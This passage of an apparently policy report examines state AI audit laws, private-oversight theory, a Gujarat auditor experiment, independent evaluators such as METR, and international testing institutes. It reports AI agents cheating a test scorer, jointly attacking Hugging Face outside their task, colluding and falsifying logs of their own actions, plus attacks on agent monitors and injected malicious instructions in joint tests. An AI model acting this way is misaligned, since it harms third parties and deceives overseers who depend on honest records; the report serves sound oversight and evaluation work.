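New York is the only one of the three states to create a dedicated office. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts the office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid its share of the costs. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so filing it registers the company without licensing its models.

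The office will receive reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours and, about every three months, summaries of any assessments developers have made of catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. It can make rules, and the attorney general can sue for penalties as large as those in Illinois. The Act doesn't set the number of staff or their qualifications. If the office hires well, it could learn more from these confidential summaries than Illinois officials will learn from a heavily redacted audit.

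New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes has since introduced two bills that would bring the law closer to an audit system. One provides for a verifier, hired by the developer, to check whether the developer follows its framework (New York State Senate). The other, introduced in May 2026, would have the office set minimum standards for those frameworks by July 2028 (New York State Senate, 2026). The second bill would address the main weakness of the Illinois audits, that developers write the frameworks they are audited against.

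| | Illinois | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody, under these two laws | Nobody |
| Standard for the audit | The developer's own framework and the Act's disclosure rules | Industry standards where they exist, and the verifier's own methods | None |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The developer | The party being audited | Not applicable |
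| What the auditor discloses | Staff, conflicts of interest, methods and evidence | Qualifications and procedures; designated verifiers also report on funding | Not applicable |
| Who receives the report | The developer, then the state and public in redacted form | The party being audited | Not applicable |
| Who supervises for the state | Emergency agency and attorney general | Government Operations Agency | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

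### The theory of private oversight

Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the best-known theory behind such laws in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident. It licenses private regulators, which choose their own methods and compete for customers, and requires AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The government then checks whether the companies under each regulator achieve the outcomes, and withdraws the regulator's licence if they don't.

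This division of labour is meant to keep political choices with the government and technical work with specialists. A private regulator could redesign a test in weeks, without new legislation, and pay its engineers far more than a civil service would allow. The American testing centre, with its $10 million budget, and the EU, with its rigid pay scales, would find it hard to match those salaries. Competition also gives regulators a reason to find cheaper and better tests, because a developer would rather pay for a two-week examination than a two-month one that finds the same faults.

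*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers certified by a government-authorised private body would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. If a certifier proved negligent, the government could revoke the certifier's authority, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection. Developers would therefore have some reason to avoid certifiers known to be lenient.

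In both schemes, developers choose among the private bodies, so the easiest one to satisfy may win the most business. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive to be lenient before 2008, when the issuers of mortgage securities paid for the ratings, and many top-rated securities later failed. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government monitors outcomes, so a lenient regulator eventually loses its licence. That could work for frequent accidents, but if the outcome is a catastrophe that should never happen, a lenient regulator and a strict one may have identical records for years.

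The other objection is about who writes the standards. The people who know most about frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, or used to. California's working groups must include such engineers, which will probably make the standards more practical but may also favor rules that the largest companies already meet and their smaller competitors can't afford to. The law doesn't set the number of seats for safety experts or require anyone on a working group to represent the public.

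The state laws adopt different parts of the theory. Illinois requires developers to hire auditors but doesn't license the auditors, while California will designate auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Neither law defines a safety outcome that the state could use to judge an auditor.

Other governments are considering fuller versions. Under a draft federal bill from one Democrat and one Republican, the federal government would license verification organisations and large developers would hire them (DLA Piper, 2026). Virginia has ordered its officials to study whether a similar system is feasible. The Illinois law would let a company comply with a federal audit requirement instead of the state's if the federal one were at least roughly as strict.

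### Why developers supported the laws

OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly backed the California bills. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has also endorsed using the common approach of the California, New York and Illinois laws as a basis for a national standard, an idea it calls "reverse federalism".

Supporters of the laws can welcome this, because companies that already let outsiders test their models lose little by accepting a common system and gain if less careful competitors have to join it. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, argued that AI needs more oversight as the public learns about its risks, according to CIO Dive. The auditing industry likes the idea too. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, supported an early draft of AB 1405, according to an article on its own website (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California’s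 Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*).

Critics can point out that the California bills require little of developers. A company can endorse SB 813 and never hire a verifier without breaking the law. It can also cite the system as evidence that the state has dealt with the problem. The Illinois Act is more burdensome for developers, so whether they defend its audit requirement when Congress debates overriding state laws will be a better test of their intentions.

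The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 in 2025. According to Citizen Portal's automated summary of the hearing, it told legislators that the bill was premature because auditing had no objective standards, and that a register without clear standards would lead to uneven audits and breed distrust. This objection is partly right. The final law requires auditors to follow industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which implies that they may not be. But a profession rarely develops standards before it has customers, and the first Illinois audits will at least produce public descriptions of their methods that later auditors can copy or criticise.

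Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills but also called for "robust, national regulations", according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

### An experiment with factory auditors

The best evidence on what happens when companies pay their own auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each year, large polluting plants there had to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured emissions at the plant and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

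Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. They took 473 plants and assigned about half of them at random to the new system. The others continued to hire auditors as before. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned each auditor to a plant at random.
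- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

The technicians also visited plants under the old system, which let the researchers check how honest its auditors were. Those auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing them to let plants pass.

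Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where they had been assigned at random and the plant did not control their income. Because the same people behaved differently with the same equipment, it is hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest auditors or a lack of skill.

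Plants under the new system also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure of emissions. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Honest reports helped reduce pollution because the regulator could act on them.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central fund, for example, might not get the same result.

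### What the states adopted and what would transfer to AI

None of the three laws assigns auditors to companies, pays them from a common fund, or requires anyone to repeat their work. Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but neither state stops a developer from replacing its auditor the year after a harsh report.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and expects to keep it as a client for five years. If a harsh report has a 40 per cent chance of ending the relationship, it costs her an expected $2 million. If she is caught writing a falsely favourable report, she loses her whole business, worth $20 million. Honesty is more profitable only if the chance of being caught is above 10 per cent. Illinois won't routinely check auditors' work, so the chance there depends mainly on whistleblowers and on how soon something goes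 wrong.

Routine checks could raise the chance of catching false findings. Suppose an audit contains 100 separate findings, and the state picks ten at random for a second team to repeat. If one finding is false, the team has a 10 per cent chance of catching it. If five are false, the chance of catching at least one is about 42 per cent, or about 68 per cent if the team repeats 20 findings. The checks therefore work best against an auditor who is lenient throughout.

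That calculation holds only if the second team can tell whether a finding is false. In Gujarat it could, because two people who measure the same chimney with the same method should get nearly the same number. Some AI findings can be checked this way, such as whether a company ran a test it promised to run. But if a company's framework commits it to "adequate" safeguards, two honest auditors could disagree about whether it kept that commitment. Repeat checks would be much more useful if the standard were more precise, and under the Illinois law the developer decides how precise it is.

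Random assignment would also be harder than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors. Only a handful of AI developers have models large enough for the Illinois law to cover. If five audit firms were qualified and three had recently worked for the developer, the state could choose from only two. Developers would also object to giving an auditor they didn't choose access to their most valuable secrets, and they would have more reason to object than a factory owner whose smoke is being measured. As a compromise, the state could let each company reject one or two firms before the draw.

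A common fund would be easier to set up. Illinois and New York already plan to charge large developers for the cost of running their laws. Illinois could amend its Act so that this charge also covered the audits, and its emergency agency could then pay the auditors. Developers would still bear the cost, as drug companies do at the FDA, but they could no longer choose which auditor got the money.

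Repeat checks require staff more than money. Someone in the emergency agency would have to choose which findings to recheck, hire a second team to do it, and decide which team was right when they disagreed. The Gujarat regulator had measured pollution for years before the experiment and had engineers who knew what a chimney reading should look like.

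## Independent evaluators working with AI companies

From 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire outside auditors. A few small organisations already examine frontier models by agreement with their developers, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some of them work inside the companies. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Another, Apollo Research, looks for signs that a model could covertly work against its developer. Neither has legal power, so apart from public information, they learn only what a company agrees to show them.

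### The work and the money

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that some outside evaluations assess a company's safety procedures rather than its models. METR did both kinds in 2026. Its *Updates* lists pre-release tests of new OpenAI and Anthropic models, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and two three-week exercises in which METR staff attacked the systems the two companies use to monitor their own agents. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses.

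For one review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR (2026) published an opinion on each version and promised another if the public text changed significantly. Readers of the redacted report at least know that someone outside the company has read the missing parts.

Donations pay for most of this work. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Britain's AI Security Institute is one of its funders, and a contract with the EU's AI Office supplies a small part of its income. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about seven times the annual budget of the US federal testing centre.

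METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which can be worth a great deal. Donors could pay for the same use of public models, but they can't supply unreleased models or a company's internal records, so METR still depends on the companies for what it most needs.

In return for access, companies restrict what evaluators can publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract under which an evaluator can't publish confidential information without the company's consent. Companies have some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though the key was for public models and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

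### What each degree of access can show

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors could examine a company much more closely if they had access to its model's inner workings and to information about how the company built and used the model. Most outside audits of leading models at the time were black-box, meaning the auditor could send the model questions and read its answers but could not look inside it.

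Anyone with an account can test the public product. If Heron's chatbot explains how to break into a particular network, the examiner has shown that the product was unsafe that day. If it refuses, she can't tell whether the model can't produce the answer or a filter blocked it.

She can find out by querying the model with its filters off, and she can test versions that aren't yet on sale. But her results show only the minimum Heron can do, since it may fail a task because she gave it poor instructions or because it detected that it was being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR it was "very difficult" to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested.

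Access to Heron's internals allows stronger tests. The examiner can retrain the model slightly so that it stops refusing, then see whether it completes tasks it had refused before. She can also use its weights to design better attacks on its safeguards, and search its calculations for patterns that accompany lies. Searching for these patterns is still unreliable, and Goyal and colleagues found that deeper access did not always help detect unfamiliar kinds of lies.

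None of these tests would show how Larkfield uses Heron in-house, or whether a manager ignored a warning about it. To find that out, the examiner needs access to the company's staff and records. Training data can help her work out where a behaviour came from, and she can use the company's own test results to decide where to look next.

A company can grant these kinds of access in any combination. An examiner might, for example, read thousands of internal records about a model she is never allowed to run. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers can't interpret an audit without knowing what the auditor could see.

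Records have become more important as agents work for longer without supervision. According to The Decoder, METR set out in July 2026 what outsiders would need to investigate an agent's misbehaviour thoroughly. They should be able to run every model involved to see whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, someone would retrain the model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

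### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote audits of frontier developers. He and his co-authors proposed four levels of assurance to show readers how far to trust an audit. The levels depend on how much time and access the auditor has and how much she must take on the company's word.

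At Level 1, an auditor examines particular systems with limited time and access. Fortune (2026) likened this to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use. Levels 2 and 3 add access and reduce the auditor's reliance on the company. At Level 4, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The Decoder calls this "treaty-grade", or strong enough for governments that don't trust each other.

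Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. By their estimate, ordinary practice at the start of 2026 had reached only the lowest level. That seems fair for typical pre-launch testing, though METR's reviews of unredacted reports already went somewhat further.

Level 4 is difficult because an auditor has to know that she has seen everything relevant. A company might hand over a thousand genuine documents and leave out the ten that matter. The auditor could ask for a complete index, but the company would compile that too and could leave out the same ten documents.

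AVERI's funding raises a question about its independence. By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage said that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but employees who own shares in a developer also have a stake in how strict the audits are. METR refuses gifts from employees of these companies.

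### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows that an evaluator can learn a lot from a company's records but may still have to take a lot on trust. On 29 July 2026 OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff and a Redwood researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, examine what its agents had done. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

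They agreed on seven questions, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists: which models were involved, what their instructions were, what the agents did and in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they hid what they were doing, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI added the last question.

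OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, and then about 200 more. It had selected them by searching for signs of the attack. During a second visit, the investigators checked how much this selection had missed. They drew 100 random messages from a board the agents had used to communicate, found 15 about the attack and tried to trace the agent that wrote each one. They seemed to have that agent's transcript for only three of the 15.

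A sample of 15 is too small for a precise estimate, since three in 15 is compatible with a true share of about 4 to 48 per cent. OpenAI repeated the check with around 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity. It then invited the team back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author.

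During the third visit, the investigators learned that some agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The visit also changed how sure they were of their other findings. If the investigation had ended after the second visit, as it nearly did, its report would have left out the falsification, one of its three main findings.

The first of those findings was that the agents, which OpenAI had meant to work in isolation, cooperated on a large scale. Roughly 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it had not intended to release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

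The second was that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be broken in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined it partly because they were inclined to help other agents. A few briefly considered alerting a human, but the investigators found none that did.

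About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The ones the team found were small experiments and easy to spot. The team couldn't rule out more skilful falsification, which would be harder to detect.

### What the investigators could not check

The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would behave the same way again. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and accept OpenAI's assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts, although they saw no sign of redaction.

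The team also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average transcript was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 120,000 words a day would need about 65 working years to finish 1,300 transcripts. The team gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The assistant was an awkward choice because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was deceptive. The investigators found no specific case in which it had lied, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Larger investigations will probably face this problem too, unless they can use a model from a different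 company. A developer may be reluctant to let a competitor's model read its records.

Other limits came from the agreement with OpenAI. The investigation covered events up to 13 July, so it left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also left out their use of unauthorised message boards in training since May. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix them. It also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, which may be the most useful thing to know for preventing another attack.

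OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. It allowed the team to quote 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, out of more than 100 in the private version of the report. But METR could say whether a redaction had removed something important, and it stated that none had, except where the report noted otherwise.

The investigators acknowledged that they were worried their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement when they drafted and edited it. They stand by their conclusions. An accident investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about whether companies would invite them in.

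OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day. METR had not seen it beforehand or checked its claims, so METR's account is not an independent audit of OpenAI's.

### The promise of employee-level access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same in response. Under Anthropic's plan, evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could watch models being trained, talk to staff and examine how the company uses its models. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

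The companies choose the evaluators. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025.

Other evaluators object to that kind of arrangement. In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, they argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, should control their own findings, and should be protected from retaliation. Faculty may do honest work, but a harsh report could cost its parent company much more than the evaluation contract is worth. Boeing employees had a similar conflict of interest when the FAA delegated checks of Boeing aircraft to them.

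In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access. METR doesn't accept money from AI companies, so it has no paid work from them to lose. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners. He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

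Krell is right that evaluators can't cover the whole company. They could still learn a lot from a well-chosen sample, as the message check at OpenAI showed, provided they choose it themselves.

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over the evaluators' reports. The companies feared that embedded staff could carry trade secrets to rivals. Within days, Anthropic appeared to soften its position. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

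Oddly, Anthropic's distinction gives more freedom to established evaluators such as METR, which could most easily turn down a contract, than to newcomers, which may need one.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. The commentator thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR's study is about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

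| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; the scope of a second, broader study is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of alignment | Six weeks; no public results about models used only in-house |
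| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

These are useful studies by capable groups. METR will be able to sample saved versions of the model from different stages of training, which could help answer the question its earlier investigation had to leave out. But the evaluators have far less access than employees do. They can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain staff. None of the four will examine whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

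Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI are fairly good. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

The terms are weaker for what staff tell Apollo, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report, but it would also make it harder to publish an employee's true account without supporting documents. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can at least report that it declined.

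Employees may also be afraid to talk. That autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the firings, interviews are a poor way to find out what is going wrong if employees are afraid to talk.

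The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have described cover what evaluators may see and publish, but give them no power to halt a training run or delay a release. An evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company and, within the limits on confidential information, the public.

### Do the companies decide the questions?

The main objection to voluntary access is that the companies decide what evaluators can investigate. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so. The agreements partly support her view. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment at OpenAI but got a study of one training run. In July it had published a list of questions for investigating incidents, but the agreement on Hugging Face left out several, including whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

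Evaluators and their donors, as well as companies, narrow the questions that get studied. METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and its donors fund that work, so it wouldn't necessarily use an extra month at OpenAI to find out whether a model treats job applicants fairly. All four pilots at OpenAI concern alignment and safeguards, so these evaluators might not examine discrimination even with full access.

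One argument for voluntary access is that it produces evidence outsiders could not get any other way. In the spring of 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. Testers limited to public products could not have given such a specific warning. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents organised an attack that nobody at the company had authorised.

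Accurate evidence can still give a misleading picture of a whole company. Suppose a developer has ten areas of risk, three of them with serious problems, and an evaluator has time to examine four. If she picks the four at random, there is a one in six chance that she will miss all three problems. If the company knows where the problems are and picks the areas, it can make sure that she misses them, even though everything in her report would be true.

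A company can hide only the problems it knows about. Developers often don't fully understand what their models are doing, and they have commercial reasons to find out before, for example, an agent breaks into a customer's network. METR found weaknesses in monitoring systems that the companies presumably wanted to work. OpenAI also gave METR more data after learning how incomplete its first selection was. Voluntary access is therefore more reliable for finding problems that a company wants to discover than for exposing embarrassing ones it already knows about.

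Evaluators can reduce this weakness by publishing what they asked to see and what the company refused. METR did part of this by listing topics from its earlier proposal that the investigation would not cover. Readers then know what the evidence doesn't cover, and the company doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. But a company embarrassed by a list of refusals may not invite the evaluator back, and can hire a less demanding one instead.

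A regulator could remove some of that pressure by collecting information about refused requests itself. The EU's AI Office already asks developers what access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations. It could also ask which requests they turned down and why, and a developer that refused to answer would risk a fine.

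## The international network: countries that cannot build everything themselves

METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI gave it access, and the EU can demand documents because developers don't want to lose the European market. Governments like Kenya's or Australia's have less leverage over developers. Most countries have no leading AI developer, and few can afford a full set of tests. They can rely on other countries' findings, share tests, or specialise in something others neglect.

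Relying on other countries' work is cheapest, but that work can stop, as it did when the White House halted the American centre's reports. Specialising gives a small institute something to trade. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Chaney, 2026), an Australian MP argues that A$100 million a year could make Australia a world leader in AI safety. That is a tiny share of the federal budget but about 13 times the institute's current funding.

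Sharing tests can save a lot of work. Suppose ten institutes each want the same ten tests, and each test takes 30 person-weeks to build and three to run. An institute working alone needs 330 person-weeks, or about eight people for a year. If each institute builds one test and borrows the other nine, it needs 60 person-weeks, or less than two people for a year. But it then depends on what nine other governments choose to test.

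Ten members set up a network for this kind of cooperation in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. India has an institute but is not a member.

### Six smaller institutes

| Country | Host | Budget | Staff | Stated purpose or recent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year | Still recruiting | Test models, support regulators, shape AI governance in Australia's interests |
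| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | CA$50 million over five years | – | Guidance on what evaluators should publish |
| Japan | Information Technology Promotion Agency | – | About 23 | Joint tests of AI agents |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year | – | Joint tests of agents, guidance on testing whole AI systems |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 10 to 20 billion won a year, tentatively | At least 30 planned | Joint tests, including the effect of a model's size |
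| India | IndiaAI Mission, with universities and other partners | Possibly 200 million rupees to start | – | Standards, local risks, research on Indian data |

A dash marks a missing figure. Australia's budget comes from a government table published by the Parliament of Australia. The other sums come from launch announcements or early estimates, so actual spending may differ. At recent exchange rates, the five budgets total less than half of the British institute's reported annual budget of £66 million.

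Australia's AI Safety Institute lists testing new models among its goals, but funding doesn't immediately give it the means to do so. Papers released by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that the institute had begun to monitor risks and work with foreign partners, while other functions would have to wait for computer systems and staff. Tim Ayres, the responsible minister, said the institute would advise and not regulate, according to AAP's *AI on a budget*.

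India made a similar choice. In October 2024 its technology ministry consulted universities, civil-society groups and companies including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about a safety institute. The plan shifted from regulation toward setting standards, identifying risks and detecting harm. When the government announced the institute in January 2025, it promised research based on Indian data and the country's social and linguistic diversity. A central hub would share the work with universities and companies.

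This approach suits a country that mostly uses models built elsewhere. An Indian institute would struggle to inspect a training run in California, but it can find out whether a chatbot gives a Telugu speaker worse medical advice than an English speaker. But a standard doesn't oblige a foreign developer to fix the chatbot. Some of the companies consulted also had an interest in avoiding regulation, though that doesn't show they caused the shift.

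### What happened when nine members ran one test

In 2025 every member of the network except the United States took part in a joint test of AI agents. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

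For the fraud and leaks strand, the team collected 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Most came from public test sets, but Kenya wrote ten about fraud. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do harm. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction, or the request left out a detail, such as which of two people with the same name should receive a document.

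Singapore ran the tasks on two models, using simulated tools so that no real money or data could move. Two other models judged each agent's actions, and people from the participating institutes judged them separately. Across the languages, one agent passed about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the other about 23 per cent.

The failures counted in these figures aren't necessarily dangerous behaviour, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent task or using a tool incorrectly. With 156 tasks, a result of 46 per cent has a margin of sampling error of about eight points either way, and the team ran each combination of model and language only once. Seah and colleagues therefore treat the exercise mainly as a test of the methods.

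The human judges disagreed about what counted as harm, such as whether an agent could safely send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Some judges gave every case a pass or fail, while others were more willing to mark a case as impossible to assess. If 20 of the 156 tasks were borderline, and one country passed them all while another failed them all, their pass rates would differ by about 13 percentage points for identical behaviour.

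The AI judges were less reliable still. They disagreed with the human verdict in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the model and language, and were usually more lenient. In one task, they saw nothing wrong with an instruction for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that let a model mark its tests to save money would therefore get the worst marking in languages that the richest institutes are least likely to check.

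Translation also caused errors. Translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the tool the agent had to use, so the tool failed. A low score in one language might therefore reflect a bad translation rather than a less safe model.

The instructions to the AI judges asked them to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. France noticed this flaw and tried a version without the question. South Korea varied a setting that controls how random a model's answers are and found no significant difference in safety. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, with one unexplained exception. Small institutes can do this kind of useful work without access to unreleased models.

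### Removing "safety" from the name

After meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, which it said had to keep pace with the technology. It also linked public trust to the adoption of AI. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

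The official reasons are plausible, since the members had already spent much of their time on methods. But a name about measurement was also easier for all of them to accept. Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from their own institutes' names earlier that year, while Australia had announced a new AI Safety Institute only two weeks before.

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the American centre joined to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A Kenyan official might want the same test for a different purpose, such as protecting people from fraud.

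The members have agreed on how to run a test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of consensus, including that evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. Evaluators should also decide on their purpose before they start, which the members could agree on because they didn't have to choose that purpose themselves. The members left open what evaluators should prioritise, how much they should publish, and whether a test should start from a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm.

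Their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July. It helps outside evaluators choose existing tests, get a model to perform at its best and find errors in the results, and it warns that automation can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily score. The guidance does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results, and it leaves most questions about agents to other guides. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that same month. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members will pay particular attention to agents next.

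The smaller institutes addressed some of the open questions. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while holding back details that could help someone build a weapon. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. If a health ministry will buy a chatbot whatever the test results, for example, an institute with one month to spare should test something else.

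### Whose priorities come with the tests?

Lazar and Nelson objected that a narrow technical agenda decides which harms count. Okolo and Raji (2026) raise a similar objection about relations between countries in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, arguing that a few rich states and companies set the terms on which everyone else governs AI. They define the Global Majority as countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have been economically marginalised and whose people others have treated as racial minorities. These countries often have to use models trained on Western data and follow rules written for other conditions.

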